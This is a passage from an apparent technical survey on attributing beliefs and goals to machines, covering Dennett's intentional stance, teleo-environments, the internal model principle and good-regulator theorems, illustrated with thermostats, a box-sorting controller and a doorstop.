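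Under this construction, even a badly designed thermostat solves some POMDP optimally. An interpretation is therefore only as interesting as the observer's reasons for choosing that POMDP, such as a designer's specification or a problem the machine actually faces. Once the observer has fixed the POMDP, a machine whose action is even slightly suboptimal in one state does not count as solving it at all.

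### The link with information states

The theory of POMDPs already included machines that keep a summary instead of a complete record. Hauskrecht calls a summary a *sufficient information state* if it gives the same probabilities as the full history of actions and observations, both for the current hidden state and for the next observation after any given action. Belief states qualify, and so can other quantities if one can update them from the last action and the new observation.

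Biehl and Virgo suspected that the machines in their definition are closely related to these information states, and in a footnote called the two "probably equivalent". They left the precise relation open, but part of it is easy to work out. Given a sufficient information state and an optimal policy, one can build a Moore machine that always takes the optimal action and updates the summary accordingly. This machine meets both of Biehl and Virgo's conditions on the summaries that can arise.

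The reverse direction is less straightforward, because Hauskrecht's update rule has to work for every action, whereas a Moore machine has a next state only for the action it outputs. For example, Biehl and Virgo's machine at m = 0.5 has no rule for what state would follow action 1. Adding such rules can require new states, because the existing ones may not represent the resulting belief. The two notions are therefore not equivalent as they stand, though they may agree on all the histories the machine can produce.

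Later work in the same programme has not settled this question. The 2025 theorem does not cover it, and McGregor and colleagues leave internal states out of their theory.

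## Dennett's intentional stance and attribution from behaviour alone

An observer applying the test that Biehl and Virgo propose has to know a machine's internal states and how they change. People attribute beliefs and desires to one another without such knowledge, and Dennett's work on the intentional stance tries to explain how this works and when it is justified. McGregor and colleagues formalise a similar situation, in which an observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs but nothing about what is inside it.

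### Belief as successful prediction

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a design stance alongside the physical and intentional stances. An observer taking the design stance assumes that an alarm clock works as its maker intended, predicts that it will ring at the set time, and needs physics only if, say, someone fills the clock with liquid helium. An observer taking the intentional stance works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

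Dennett's basic rule is to attribute to a system, as beliefs, all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. He also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and weakens that assumption where the system falls short.

On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations. It really believes something if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. An obvious objection is that everything would then have beliefs. An observer could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and this interpretation would correctly predict that the lectern will not move. Dennett replies that the interpretation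 adds no predictive power, because the observer already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

Robert Nozick suggested a harder case, in which Martians understand physics so well that they can predict every movement on Wall Street particle by particle. They would not need the intentional stance, so it might seem that people have beliefs only from the point of view of less capable observers. Dennett answers that these Martians would still miss a pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless other movements of the fingers and vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see that each is a way of ordering the shares. An observer may choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

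Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a set of pictures of 900 dots, in which blocks of black and white dots form five black bars and a computer has added random errors. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If there are only a few errors, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code can list the exceptions in about 730 bits on average. Describing the bars takes far fewer than the remaining 170 bits, so they are still a real pattern. If half the dots are wrong, the exceptions alone take about 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing.

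Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real because they belong to a pattern of this kind in behaviour. The pattern can have exceptions, so people can have beliefs even though they are sometimes forgetful or irrational. There may also be more than one such pattern. Two interpretations might predict a person about equally well, and Dennett thinks there would then be no further fact about which was correct.

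Dennett expects alternative interpretations to matter little for people, because their many connections with the world rule out most of them. A simple thermostat has few connections. With a different sensor and output, it could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about its mechanism ties its states to temperature. An engineer could give it eyes to notice shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition would make it harder to find another setting in which the same device would work, and so harder to interpret it as having beliefs about anything but heating a room.

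### Prediction and consistency compared

Dennett judges an attribution of beliefs by how well it predicts the system's behaviour, while Biehl and Virgo judge it by whether it is consistent with the system's physical dynamics. An observer who knows those dynamics could in principle predict the behaviour without mentioning beliefs, so better prediction cannot justify the attribution.

An ordinary thermostat passes both tests, though it barely passes Dennett's. He calls it a degenerate case and says that the intentional stance is a handy crutch for people who don't understand the mechanism, but that an engineer can manage without it.

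The thermostat with cut wires, hanging in a cave that is always at 22 °C, passes only the consistency test. An observer can interpret it as believing that the cave is at 22 °C, and nothing ever happens that should change this belief. But attributing the belief doesn't help the observer predict anything, so for Dennett this thermostat is no more a believer than the lectern is.

A thermostat that works normally, except that it fails to switch off once in a million warm readings, still does well on Dennett's test because the intentional stance predicts it almost perfectly. Under the Bayesian consistency check, however, this rare fault forces "on" and "off" to share one belief, as rare miscounts did for the coin counter, unless the observer claims that the thermostat, when on, considers warm readings impossible.

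The criteria also differ on false beliefs. If a plumber connects the thermostat to a float and a valve, Dennett's rule attributes to it beliefs about the water in the tank, since those are the truths its new connections make available. The consistency test allows this interpretation too, but it also allows the observer to keep saying that the thermostat believes it is heating a room.

### Comparing the stances numerically

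Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. They describe a system either as a *device*, by stating how it responds to its inputs, or as an *agent*, by stating its goal. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is easier to describe as an agent even when it only reacts to the current position, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than the enormous list of seemingly arbitrary numbers needed to describe it as a device.

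Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting".

Their calculation begins with even odds. Let D be the probability of the observed actions averaged over a set of possible devices, and let G be the same for a set of possible agents. Bayes' rule then gives

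P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move based on its previous move and what is in the square ahead. An agent takes a shortest route to one balloon, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. The table gives −ln D and −ln G for five paths, and a lower number means a better explanation. A difference of 1 between the two numbers changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

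| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The inefficient path to the blue balloon favours an agent even more strongly, because no simple set of reactions leads to such an awkward place. Neither the agent description nor the device description explains the random path well, but the calculation gives a 92 per cent probability that a device produced it.

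Whether the triangle looks like a device or an agent depends on which devices and agents the observer considers. On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. The device description scores 64.5 and the description as an agent with a fixed goal scores 92.1, so the triangle looks like a device. If the observer also allows agents that occasionally change their goal, the agent score falls to 30.3 and the triangle looks like an agent.

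Orseau and colleagues face a related difficulty when they allow every device that a computer program could describe. A program can include a general method for finding the best way to reach a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device by combining that method with a statement of the agent's goal. The observed behaviour can then favour the agent description by only a limited amount, however long the observer watches. They suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they need. But the agent description isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose lowering the initial weight of each goal.

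### Describing behaviour and an imagined world

Orseau and colleagues judge a system by one path at a time. McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows, or at least has a model of, how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They ask which combinations of beliefs and goals would make this behaviour optimal, and they do not require that attributing these beliefs and goals help with prediction.

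They represent behaviour by a *transducer*, which gives a probability for each possible next output. For each output that can occur and each input that may accompany it, the transducer also specifies another transducer that describes the behaviour from then on. For example, the transducer of a thermostat that is on outputs "heat" with certainty. After a warm reading, it becomes the transducer of a thermostat that is off. Adding a spare relay that never affects the output gives the thermostat more internal states but leaves its transducer unchanged. They call a transducer that describes an agent's behaviour a *policy*.

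This definition looks circular because it defines transducers in terms of other transducers and never reaches a simplest one. Mathematicians make such definitions rigorous with *coinduction*. Ordinary induction builds a finite object from a starting point, just as we can reach any whole number by repeatedly adding one to zero. Coinduction describes an object that may go on forever by stating what we can observe now and what remains afterwards. Two transducers are the same if they give the same probabilities for the next output and what remains after each step is also the same. McGregor and colleagues could have proved their results without coinduction, but chose it because it matches the idea of behaviour unfolding one step at a time.

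The beliefs and the goal come from a *teleo-environment*, a transducer for an imagined world. It receives the agent's actions and returns sensor values. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the agent never sees. "Nothing" means only that success has not occurred at that step, not that the agent has failed.

A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. Successes after the first don't count, unlike in Biehl and Virgo's POMDPs, where rewards add up. If a system's policy is optimal, the observer may say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants to succeed there. The definition doesn't refer to the system's actual surroundings.

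A teleo-environment therefore specifies a belief and a goal together. The observer cannot change only the goal, because the success signal is one of the outputs of the imagined world. The goal differs from a regulator's, which is to avoid failure forever. McGregor and colleagues expect similar results for agents that minimise the chance of failure, but have not worked out that version.

### Updating as if success has not yet happened

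Suppose an observer attributes a teleo-environment to a system, and the system then acts and receives a sensor value. McGregor and colleagues show that the usual update, which applies Bayes' rule to the action and the sensor value, can give the wrong new belief.

In their example, an agent succeeds on the first step with probability 0.9 and enters world X. Otherwise it does not succeed and enters world Y. Its sensors cannot distinguish the two worlds. In X it would succeed again by taking action A, and in Y it would succeed by taking action B. If the agent has one more choice and the right action always works, the possibilities are:

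| | In X (probability 0.9) | In Y (probability 0.1) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | succeeds a second time | never succeeds | 0.9 |
| Choose B | has already succeeded once | succeeds for the first time | 1 |

The agent should choose B, because its choice can make a difference only if it has not succeeded yet, and in that case it must be in Y. But ordinary Bayesian updating leaves it 90 per cent sure that it is in X. An agent with that belief that wanted to succeed from now on would choose A, even though succeeding again in X no longer matters.

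The attributed belief must therefore also take as given that every signal so far has been "nothing". In the example, this rules out X and makes Y certain, so B is the best action. The agent has not observed that every signal was "nothing", and in nine runs out of ten this is false. McGregor and colleagues call the procedure *value-laden filtering*, because the beliefs depend partly on what counts as success.

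They prove that an observer can always update in this way if the original policy is optimal among all policies. Suppose a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, and a particular action and sensor value occur. The observer updates the teleo-environment on both and on the absence of success. If the rest of the policy were not optimal for the updated teleo-environment, some other continuation would have a higher chance of success there. A new policy could then follow the original but switch to the better continuation after that action and sensor value. It would do better in this case and just as well in every other, so its overall chance of success would be higher, contradicting the assumption that the original policy was optimal.

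The theorem guarantees that the observer may attribute the updated belief, but not that it is the only belief the observer may attribute. McGregor and colleagues also describe how to return to ordinary Bayesian updating. The observer changes the imagined world so that no other success can occur after the first, and leaves everything else unchanged. This does not affect any policy's chance of succeeding at least once. In the example, ordinary updating still makes the agent 90 per cent sure that it is in X, but neither action can now succeed there, so B is the best choice.

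An observer can therefore explain the same behaviour by saying either that the agent is certain it is in Y, or that it is nearly certain it is in a version of X where nothing it does can help. Even an observer who knew the agent's behaviour completely could not use it to decide between these descriptions.

### Why behaviour cannot reveal an agent

A result by McGregor and colleagues counts against the idea that an observer could identify systems with goals by some distinctive behaviour. They say that a teleo-environment *specifies* a policy if the policy is the only optimal one for it. They prove that some teleo-environment specifies a policy exactly when the policy is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random.

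The proof that every deterministic policy qualifies uses a world that tests whether an agent follows the given policy. This world sends random sensor values and, as long as the agent does exactly what the policy would do, produces a success with probability 3/4 at each step. After a single departure from the policy, success becomes impossible. An agent that follows the policy has only a (1/4)ⁿ chance of not having succeeded after n steps, so it is certain to succeed eventually. An agent that might depart from the policy could do so before its first success, so it has some chance of never succeeding. If its first action is wrong, for example, it can succeed only at that same step, with probability 3/4.

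The other half of the proof concerns policies that involve chance. Any such policy is equivalent to picking one of two or more different policies at random and following it. The random policy's chance of success is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them must do as well or better. The random policy may be optimal, but it cannot be the only optimal one.

This means that even a thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats warm rooms and lets cold ones cool, is the perfect agent for some imagined world where responding sensibly even once would make success impossible. The construction resembles the POMDP with a hidden copy of the machine, which an observer can use to interpret any deterministic machine as acting optimally. A system that acts at random also has an interpretation, but a trivial one, because every policy is equally good in a world where success is impossible.

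McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". They direct it partly at the approach of Orseau and colleagues, which treats agents and devices as rival explanations of behaviour. If every deterministic system is optimal for some goal, being optimal for a goal cannot distinguish agents from devices.

The numerical comparison can still be useful. Orseau and colleagues considered only four goals in their grid experiments, and none was "follow this exact sequence of moves". Their general version gives less weight to goals with long descriptions, and the testing world needs a very long description because it contains a complete copy of the behaviour it tests for. The theorem shows that the comparison depends on these restrictions and weights, which the observer has to justify on other grounds. Dennett's reply about the lectern also applies, since the observer has to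 know the behaviour before inventing the world that explains it.

Worlds that specify a policy are also rather peculiar. McGregor and colleagues show that in such a world, an agent that follows the policy can never be certain it has succeeded, because after that it could do anything without lowering its chances. Every sensor value must also remain possible while the agent follows the policy, since the agent could respond in any way to an impossible value. Most tasks that people set for machines do not meet these conditions. For example, a robot that has to fetch a cup can do anything once it is certain it has delivered the cup, so the task does not specify everything the robot does.

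*Discovering Agents* proposes another definition, in which an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock might happen to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Biehl and Virgo point out that this definition takes account of how a system came about, whereas theirs depends only on the finished machine. A policy also leaves out this history, because it includes the system's responses to every sensor value but not how an engineer or natural selection would have changed those responses if the task had been different.

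### Agents with limited memory

Real agents have limited memory and computing power, so they can't follow every policy. McGregor and colleagues allow for this by comparing a policy only with others in a chosen class, such as those a machine with ten memory states could carry out. An agent that is not the best possible may still be the best in its class, and the observer can attribute beliefs and goals to it on that basis.

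Value-laden filtering remains possible if the class allows *splicing*. A class allows splicing if it contains every policy that follows one member until a particular sequence of events occurs, then continues as another member would after the same events. The proof for unlimited agents relies on splicing to attach a better continuation to an existing policy. Classes of limited-memory policies generally don't allow it, because the agent needs memory to recognise when to switch.

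The *absent-minded driver*, a problem from decision theory, shows what can go wrong. In the version that McGregor and colleagues use, a motorway has endless identical exits and the driver wants to turn off at the second. The driver has no memory at all, so at each exit they must use the same probability p of continuing and 1 − p of turning off. They succeed only if they continue once and then turn off, which has a probability of

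p(1 − p).

The highest value is 1/4, when p = 1/2. A driver who could count to two would always succeed, but among drivers without memory, tossing a fair coin at every exit is the only optimal policy. The theorem that only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal therefore doesn't hold for this class. A random policy is still a mixture of other policies, but these need memory, because tossing a coin once and repeating the result at every exit is different from tossing a new coin each time.

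If the driver continues past the first exit, value-laden filtering gives a belief that they are at the second, where the best action is to turn off. But the driver tosses the coin again. A driver who turned off with probability 0.9 at every exit might also have passed the first one, and would do better from here. The coin-tossing policy is therefore no longer optimal for the updated belief, even among drivers with no memory. An observer can attribute the original problem to the driver at the start, but cannot keep updating it in this way. The only interpretations that remain valid after updating involve other worlds, such as the trivial one in which success is impossible.

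The failure can also occur without random choice. In another example, an agent must make a special opening move and then repeat whichever signal it last received. It has only as many memory states as there are signals, so it needs all of them for repeating and has none to spare for the opening move. Its best policy is to make one state produce the opening move, even though it will sometimes respond wrongly later as a result. This policy is deterministic, but after the opening move it is no longer the best one for the remaining task.

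### What the theory leaves out of Dennett

McGregor and colleagues do not present their theory as a full account of Dennett's ideas. They think it mainly omits his claim that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. The theory determines which beliefs and goals an observer can consistently attribute to a system, but does not rank them or compare them with a physical explanation. An observer can always say that a system believes any other behaviour would make success impossible, but they suspect that this will rarely, if ever, help to explain a real agent. They think that studying agents with limited resources may solve this problem, but they have only begun to do so.

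The theory also ignores the form of an agent's beliefs. Someone may believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although both statements describe the same state of the jar. A teleo-environment represents only the world the agent supposedly believes in, so it cannot distinguish the two beliefs. The difference can affect behaviour, because a person who knows the number of biscuits may still need a moment to work out the square, or get it wrong. McGregor and colleagues expect that explaining such delays and mistakes would require considerable further mathematics, because the theory would have to describe how an agent processes information as well as which actions it takes.

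## Controllers that contain models in the control theorist's sense

McGregor and colleagues leave the inside of a system out of their theory, but control theorists make a claim about it that doesn't mention beliefs. According to their *internal model principle*, a controller that cancels a disturbance perfectly must contain a copy of the process that produces it. In March 2025, Baltieri and colleagues connected such models with attributed beliefs, although the beliefs are of a rather limited kind.

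### The internal model principle

Suppose a car's cruise control opens the throttle by 5 units for every km/h that the car is below the set speed. On a hill that needs 20 extra units, the car settles at 4 km/h too slow, because the controller supplies extra throttle only while there is an error. Making the controller ten times as sensitive reduces the error to 0.4 km/h but can't remove it. Engineers remove it with an *integrator*, which keeps a running total of past errors and opens the throttle in proportion to the total. The total rises while the car is too slow and stays constant once the error is zero, so the integrator can keep supplying the 20 units. The pull of a steady slope is also constant, so an integrator with no error to add behaves like the disturbance it cancels.

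Francis and Wonham stated the general principle in 1976 for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) quotes their condition that regulation can survive changes in the controlled system only if the controller uses feedback and includes "a suitably reduplicated model" of whatever generates the outside signals. Hepburn and Wonham (1984) proved a version for nonlinear systems in *Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds*. If errors drive the controller, tracking becomes perfect in the limit, and the controller can in a certain sense observe the source of the signals, then the controller must contain a copy of that source's dynamics. According to Bin and colleagues, the principle has since become a template for many theorems.

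### A model as a map

Baltieri and colleagues start from the most abstract versions of the principle, which need only sets and functions. Take two systems that change by themselves, without inputs. One has a set of states X and an update function upd_X, and the other has a set of states M and an update function upd_M. The second system models the first if there is a function μ: X → M (the Greek letter mu) such that

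- μ is *surjective*, meaning that every state in M corresponds to at least one state in X
- μ(upd_X(x)) = upd_M(μ(x)) for every x in X.

For example, suppose the first system cycles through 0, 1, 2, 3, and the second alternates between "even" and "odd". The function μ sends 0 and 2 to "even", and 1 and 3 to "odd". If we start from 1, stepping to 2 and then applying μ gives "even", and so does applying μ to get "odd" and then stepping. The two orders also agree for the other three numbers, so the second system is a model of the first.

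Some simplifications fail. If we send 0 and 1 to "low", and 2 and 3 to "high", then "low" has no single successor, because 0 leads to another low number and 1 leads to a high one.

This is close to Conant and Ashby's homomorphism, and it also allows trivial models. If a system consists of two parts that never affect each other, either part counts as a model of the whole, although watching one reveals nothing about the other.

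For systems with inputs, the definition requires a second surjective map, from the inputs of the modelled system to those of the model. A system without inputs has, in effect, a single input that never varies, so its model can have only one input too, and only another system without inputs can model it. This is awkward for a theory of controllers, because controllers normally respond to what they control.

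### The assumptions

Baltieri and colleagues found four assumptions behind the principle as Hepburn and Wonham present it. A small sorting machine can illustrate all four. A conveyor belt brings boxes 0, 1, 2 and 3 past a pair of guide rails in an endless cycle. Boxes 0 and 2 are wide, and boxes 1 and 3 are narrow. The controller has two states, "even", which sets the rails wide, and "odd", which sets them narrow. While each box passes, the controller receives a report of "fits", "too tight" or "too loose" for the previous box.

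Control theorists divide everything outside the controller into the *plant*, which the controller acts on, and the *environment*, which in this narrower sense is only the source of disturbances. Nothing affects the environment. The plant responds to both the environment and the controller, and the controller receives the plant's state but not the environment's. In the sorting machine, the environment is the number of the current box and the plant is the report. The target states are the combinations of environment and plant states that count as success, which in this example are those where the report is "fits".

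**Regulation from every starting state.** The full system must eventually enter the target states and remain there, wherever it starts. The sorting controller achieves this with a simple rule. After "fits", it switches the rails to the other width. After "too tight" it sets them wide, and after "too loose" it sets them narrow. This works because the report on a box arrives in time to set the rails for the next box but one, which has the same width. In the following run, the rails start out wrong:

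| Step | Box | Report on the previous box | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | fits | odd |
| 1 | 1 | too tight | even |
| 2 | 2 | too loose | even |
| 3 | 3 | fits | odd |
| 4 | 0 | fits | even |

From step 3 onwards, the rails always match the box. All 24 joint starting states (four boxes, three reports and two rail settings) lead within four steps to the same cycle of four joint states. In this cycle, each box occurs with the report "fits" and the matching rail setting.

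**No feedback on target.** Once the system has settled, the controller's next state must depend only on its current state. The sorting controller meets this condition because every report is then "fits", and it just alternates. The assumption comes from the idea that only errors drive a controller, so a controller with no error to correct runs by itself. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* points out that the early errors can still supply the information the controller needs about the environment. In the run above, the two misfits put the controller in step with the boxes, and it then stays in step without further correction.

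Baltieri and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, because many controllers violate it. Their example is a controller that has to cope with noise and whose target allows some error. Suppose an autopilot has to keep a drone within a metre of a fixed point on a gusty day. It has to respond to gusts while the drone is still on target, because waiting until the drone is a metre away would be too late. The autopilot's next state then depends on the drone's position as well as on its own current state.

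Even without noise, a margin for error can be enough to keep a controller dependent on feedback. The thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C stays on if the room is at 22 °C, but switches off after the next step if the room is at 23 °C. Both temperatures are acceptable, yet the thermostat still responds to them differently. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, an essay on whether anything about agents in general follows from the principle, similarly objects that a controller without feedback is an idealisation, because in many real control systems the error becomes small but never reaches zero.

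However, Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, derives the assumption from the requirement that regulation remain perfect when the environment and the plant vary. If they can vary enough, the same controller state will occur with every possible state of the environment and the plant. The controller still has to make the same move each time, so its next state can depend only on its current one. This justifies the assumption for controllers that regulate perfectly under a very wide range of conditions. That is a demanding requirement, and the autopilot and the thermostat do not have to meet it because they only need to stay within limits.

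The one-to-one assumption is that, once the system has settled, each environment state goes with exactly one state of the full system. In the sorting machine, box 2 always occurs with "fits" and "even", so the box number determines everything else. Suppose the controller also has a light that alternates between red and green. Whether box 2 arrives on red or green depends on how the light started, and nothing later resets the light. Two states of the full system now go with box 2, so the assumption fails, although the machine sorts boxes as well as before.

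Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate in practice, but it makes more sense as a kind of stability. Wonham compares the environment to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to an attentive but passive audience that ends up following the music, whatever it was doing before the concert. This isn't guaranteed in general. Bin and colleagues allow for nonlinear systems that can settle into several different responses to the same outside signal.

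### Two theorems

The first three assumptions are enough to prove that the controller models the full system, once both have settled. The proof uses the map that takes each settled state of the full system to the controller's part of that state. This map is surjective because the settled controller states are defined as those that occur in some settled state of the full system. It agrees with the dynamics because the controller's next state depends only on its current one. The proof is short because the assumptions are already close to the conclusion. The full system includes the controller, so in a sense the controller models a system that it is part of.

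Hepburn and Wonham's result, as Baltieri and colleagues reformulate it, is that the controller models the environment alone if the one-to-one match also holds. Each environment state then determines a state of the full system, which determines a controller state. In the sorting machine, box 2 goes to (2, fits, even) and then to "even". With the alternating light, this map does not exist, because box 2 could go to "even and red" or to "even and green", but the controller still models the full system. Baltieri and colleagues regard their theorem about the full system as the stronger of the two because it does not need the assumption they find hardest to defend.

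*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* gives the example of two clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, that both show the correct time. Their states match one-to-one, so one can read off the state of either from the other. If someone smashes the clock in Brighton, the one in Aberystwyth carries on as before. The essay concludes that the principle's notion of a model is purely correlational. The example works against versions of the principle that only require a system to stay among its good states, but it does not satisfy all four assumptions that Baltieri and colleagues list. If the clocks start at different times, nothing will bring them together, so the settled states include every combination of times and the one-to-one match fails. The theorem about the full system still applies, but it implies only that the clock in Aberystwyth is a trivial model of the pair.

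Wonham's version of the principle also requires *detectability*, which ensures that the controller's copy of the environment is complete. Detectability means that an endless record of controller states would reveal which state the settled system started in. *The internal model principle*, a plain-language account of the proof, explains why this is enough. Suppose two settled states of the full system had the same controller state. With no feedback, the controller would go through the same sequence of states from both, so no record could distinguish them. Detectability rules this out, so each settled state must have its own controller state.

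The sorting controller fails this condition because boxes 0 and 2 both start the sequence "even, odd, even, odd". Wonham suggests that one could drop the condition by merging environment states that the controller cannot distinguish. Baltieri and colleagues leave the environment unchanged and allow a coarser model.

### From models to beliefs

To obtain beliefs from a model, Baltieri and colleagues turn the map around. The belief attributed to a controller state m is the set of all states that μ sends to it:

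ψ(m) = {x ∈ X : μ(x) = m}.

These sets are never empty, because μ is surjective. For the sorting controller as a model of its environment, they are

ψ(even) = {0, 2} and ψ(odd) = {1, 3}.

An observer therefore interprets a controller in the state "even" as believing that the current box is number 0 or number 2. If the controller tracked all four numbers separately, each belief would allow only one box.

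These beliefs must also update consistently, and they fail to do so when the modelled system is the real environment. Baltieri and colleagues let the observation at each step be the state that the modelled system is about to leave. Suppose the controller is in the state "even" and the observation is 0. A perfect reasoner who knew the order of the boxes would conclude that the next box is number 1. But the controller moves to "odd", to which the observer has already assigned the belief {1, 3}. Their consistency equation does not allow an update to discard information in this way, so the interpretation fails.

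They solve this by changing the attributed model. In place of the true next state, the model allows every state that the controller cannot distinguish from it:

blurred update of x = {x′ ∈ X : μ(x′) = μ(upd_X(x))}.

| Observed box | True next box | Blurred update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | {1, 3} |
| 1 | 2 | {0, 2} |
| 2 | 3 | {1, 3} |
| 3 | 0 | {0, 2} |

The observer now interprets the controller as believing that the conveyor belt is less orderly, so that box 0 may lead to either box 1 or box 3. In the state "even", the possible observations are 0 and 2. Both give the posterior {1, 3}, which is the belief attributed to "odd". Observations 1 and 3 are subjectively impossible, so they impose no condition. The update from "odd" is also consistent, by the same reasoning with the labels exchanged.

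The general proof follows the same pattern. Let m be any controller state and x any system state in its belief ψ(m). Because μ agrees with the dynamics, the true successor of x maps to the controller's next state, upd_M(m). The blurred update is therefore the set of all states that map to upd_M(m), which is the belief ψ(upd_M(m)). This holds for every such x, so every observation that the belief allows leads to the same posterior. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a model in the control theorist's sense always induces a Bayesian filtering interpretation, with sets of possibilities in place of probabilities. Virgo and colleagues later described this result as showing that being a model implies having one.

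Virgo and colleagues' August 2025 theorem handles the same problem differently. The attributed model keeps the true order of the boxes, and the reasoner goes from {1} to {1, 3} after box 0 by forgetting. The attributed beliefs are the same as in March, but the observer now attributes to the controller an accurate model of the belt and a poor memory, rather than an inaccurate model.

### Why beliefs are the more general notion

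Beliefs obtained from a model have two properties that attributed beliefs in general do not. First, observations never affect them. A controller's belief changes from {0, 2} to {1, 3} as time passes, whatever the controller observes, because a model of a self-running system must itself run without inputs.

*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* notes that a controller without feedback cannot keep track of an environment that behaves randomly. For example, if wide and narrow boxes arrived in random order, the sorting controller's actions would soon stop matching the boxes.

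The second property is that the beliefs of different controller states never overlap, because μ sends each system state to only one controller state. Together, the beliefs cover every state of the modelled system.

Other interpretations lack one or both of these properties. When the car park counter is read as an exact count, its beliefs never overlap, but each depends on whether the last car came in or went out. The thermostat's beliefs also overlap, since it can be on or off when the room is at 22 °C. For the sorting controller with a light, the natural belief about the current box is {0, 2} in both "even and red" and "even and green". Such beliefs cannot come from a map that assigns each box to a single controller state. Baltieri and colleagues therefore call the control theorist's definition of a model too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view, and treat attributed beliefs as the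 more general notion.

Baltieri and colleagues prove only that models lead to beliefs, but with the August rule on forgetting, the converse also holds under some conditions. Suppose a machine without inputs has consistent beliefs about a system that runs by itself, and that these beliefs are non-empty, never overlap, and together cover all the system's states. Let μ send each system state to the machine state whose belief contains it. Then μ is a surjective function, and it agrees with the dynamics because the beliefs are consistent. The machine is therefore a model of the system, so the two notions coincide under these conditions.

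The August theorem also covers every controller to which the March results apply. An observer can treat the plant and the environment together as the agent's surroundings, and use the settled states of the full system as the regulating set. They form a non-empty, forward-closed set inside the target states, which is all the theorem needs. The resulting beliefs are the same as those from the full-system model, except that they leave out the controller's own state. The main differences are these:

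| | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states that must lead to success | all, eventually | at least one |
| Feedback on target | must have no effect | may have any effect |
| What the controller observes | the plant's whole state | any sensor values |
| One-to-one match | needed for a model of the environment alone | not needed |
| Goal may involve the controller's own state | no | yes |
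| Source of vague beliefs | blurred model | forgetting |
| Empty beliefs | not allowed | allowed |

The weaker assumptions do not help with the period before the sorting controller reaches its target, which is when it uses its feedback. If success means that every box fits, the settled cycle is also the largest regulating set in the August sense. A report of "too tight" is then subjectively impossible, so the controller's beliefs cannot explain why it responds to the report correctly. An observer can include such reports by counting some misfits as acceptable, but this enlarges the regulating set and makes the controller's beliefs about the boxes vaguer.

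## Telling informative attributions from trivial ones

A doorstop's only purpose is to hold a door open, and it usually does. It is therefore a good regulator, and an observer can interpret it as having beliefs. One might object that a theorem that lets us attribute beliefs to doorstops is not very informative. Virgo and colleagues raise this example themselves and accept that their theorem covers it.

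### The doorstop and the detective

The observer can describe the doorstop as an agent with one state, one action and one sensor value. The environment can be as complicated as the observer likes, and might include the door, draughts in the corridor and people who lean on the door. The good set contains the states in which the door is open, and the largest regulating set contains the states from which the door stays open for ever.

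Under this interpretation, the doorstop's only belief is that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set, meaning that the door is open and no future gust will be strong enough to shut it. A full description of the set might take many pages, but the belief never changes, because if the environment is in the set now, it will still be there after the next step. The interpretation is therefore trivial, and Virgo and colleagues doubt that anyone should take it seriously.

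Virgo and colleagues do not conclude from their theorem that designers must build a model first, since a carpenter can cut a good wedge without modelling the door. Conant and Ashby had concluded that designers have no real alternative to building one.

Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects until only the culprit is left. They expect the attributed beliefs to reflect what the detective really knows about the case. They say the difference is that the detective is highly "intertwined" with the environment, in that the solution depends on complex feedback between the detective's internal state and the state of the world. Braitenberg's carts and Beer's evolved agents fall somewhere in between. Virgo and colleagues don't define "intertwined" and say much about it remains to be worked out.

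Knowing the job is not enough to tell the two cases apart, however. Suppose a detective's job is never to accuse an innocent person, and a lazy detective accuses the butler every time without looking at any evidence. A regulator counts as good if it succeeds from at least one starting point, and the butler is guilty in some cases, so the lazy detective is a good regulator with the single unchanging belief that the butler is guilty.

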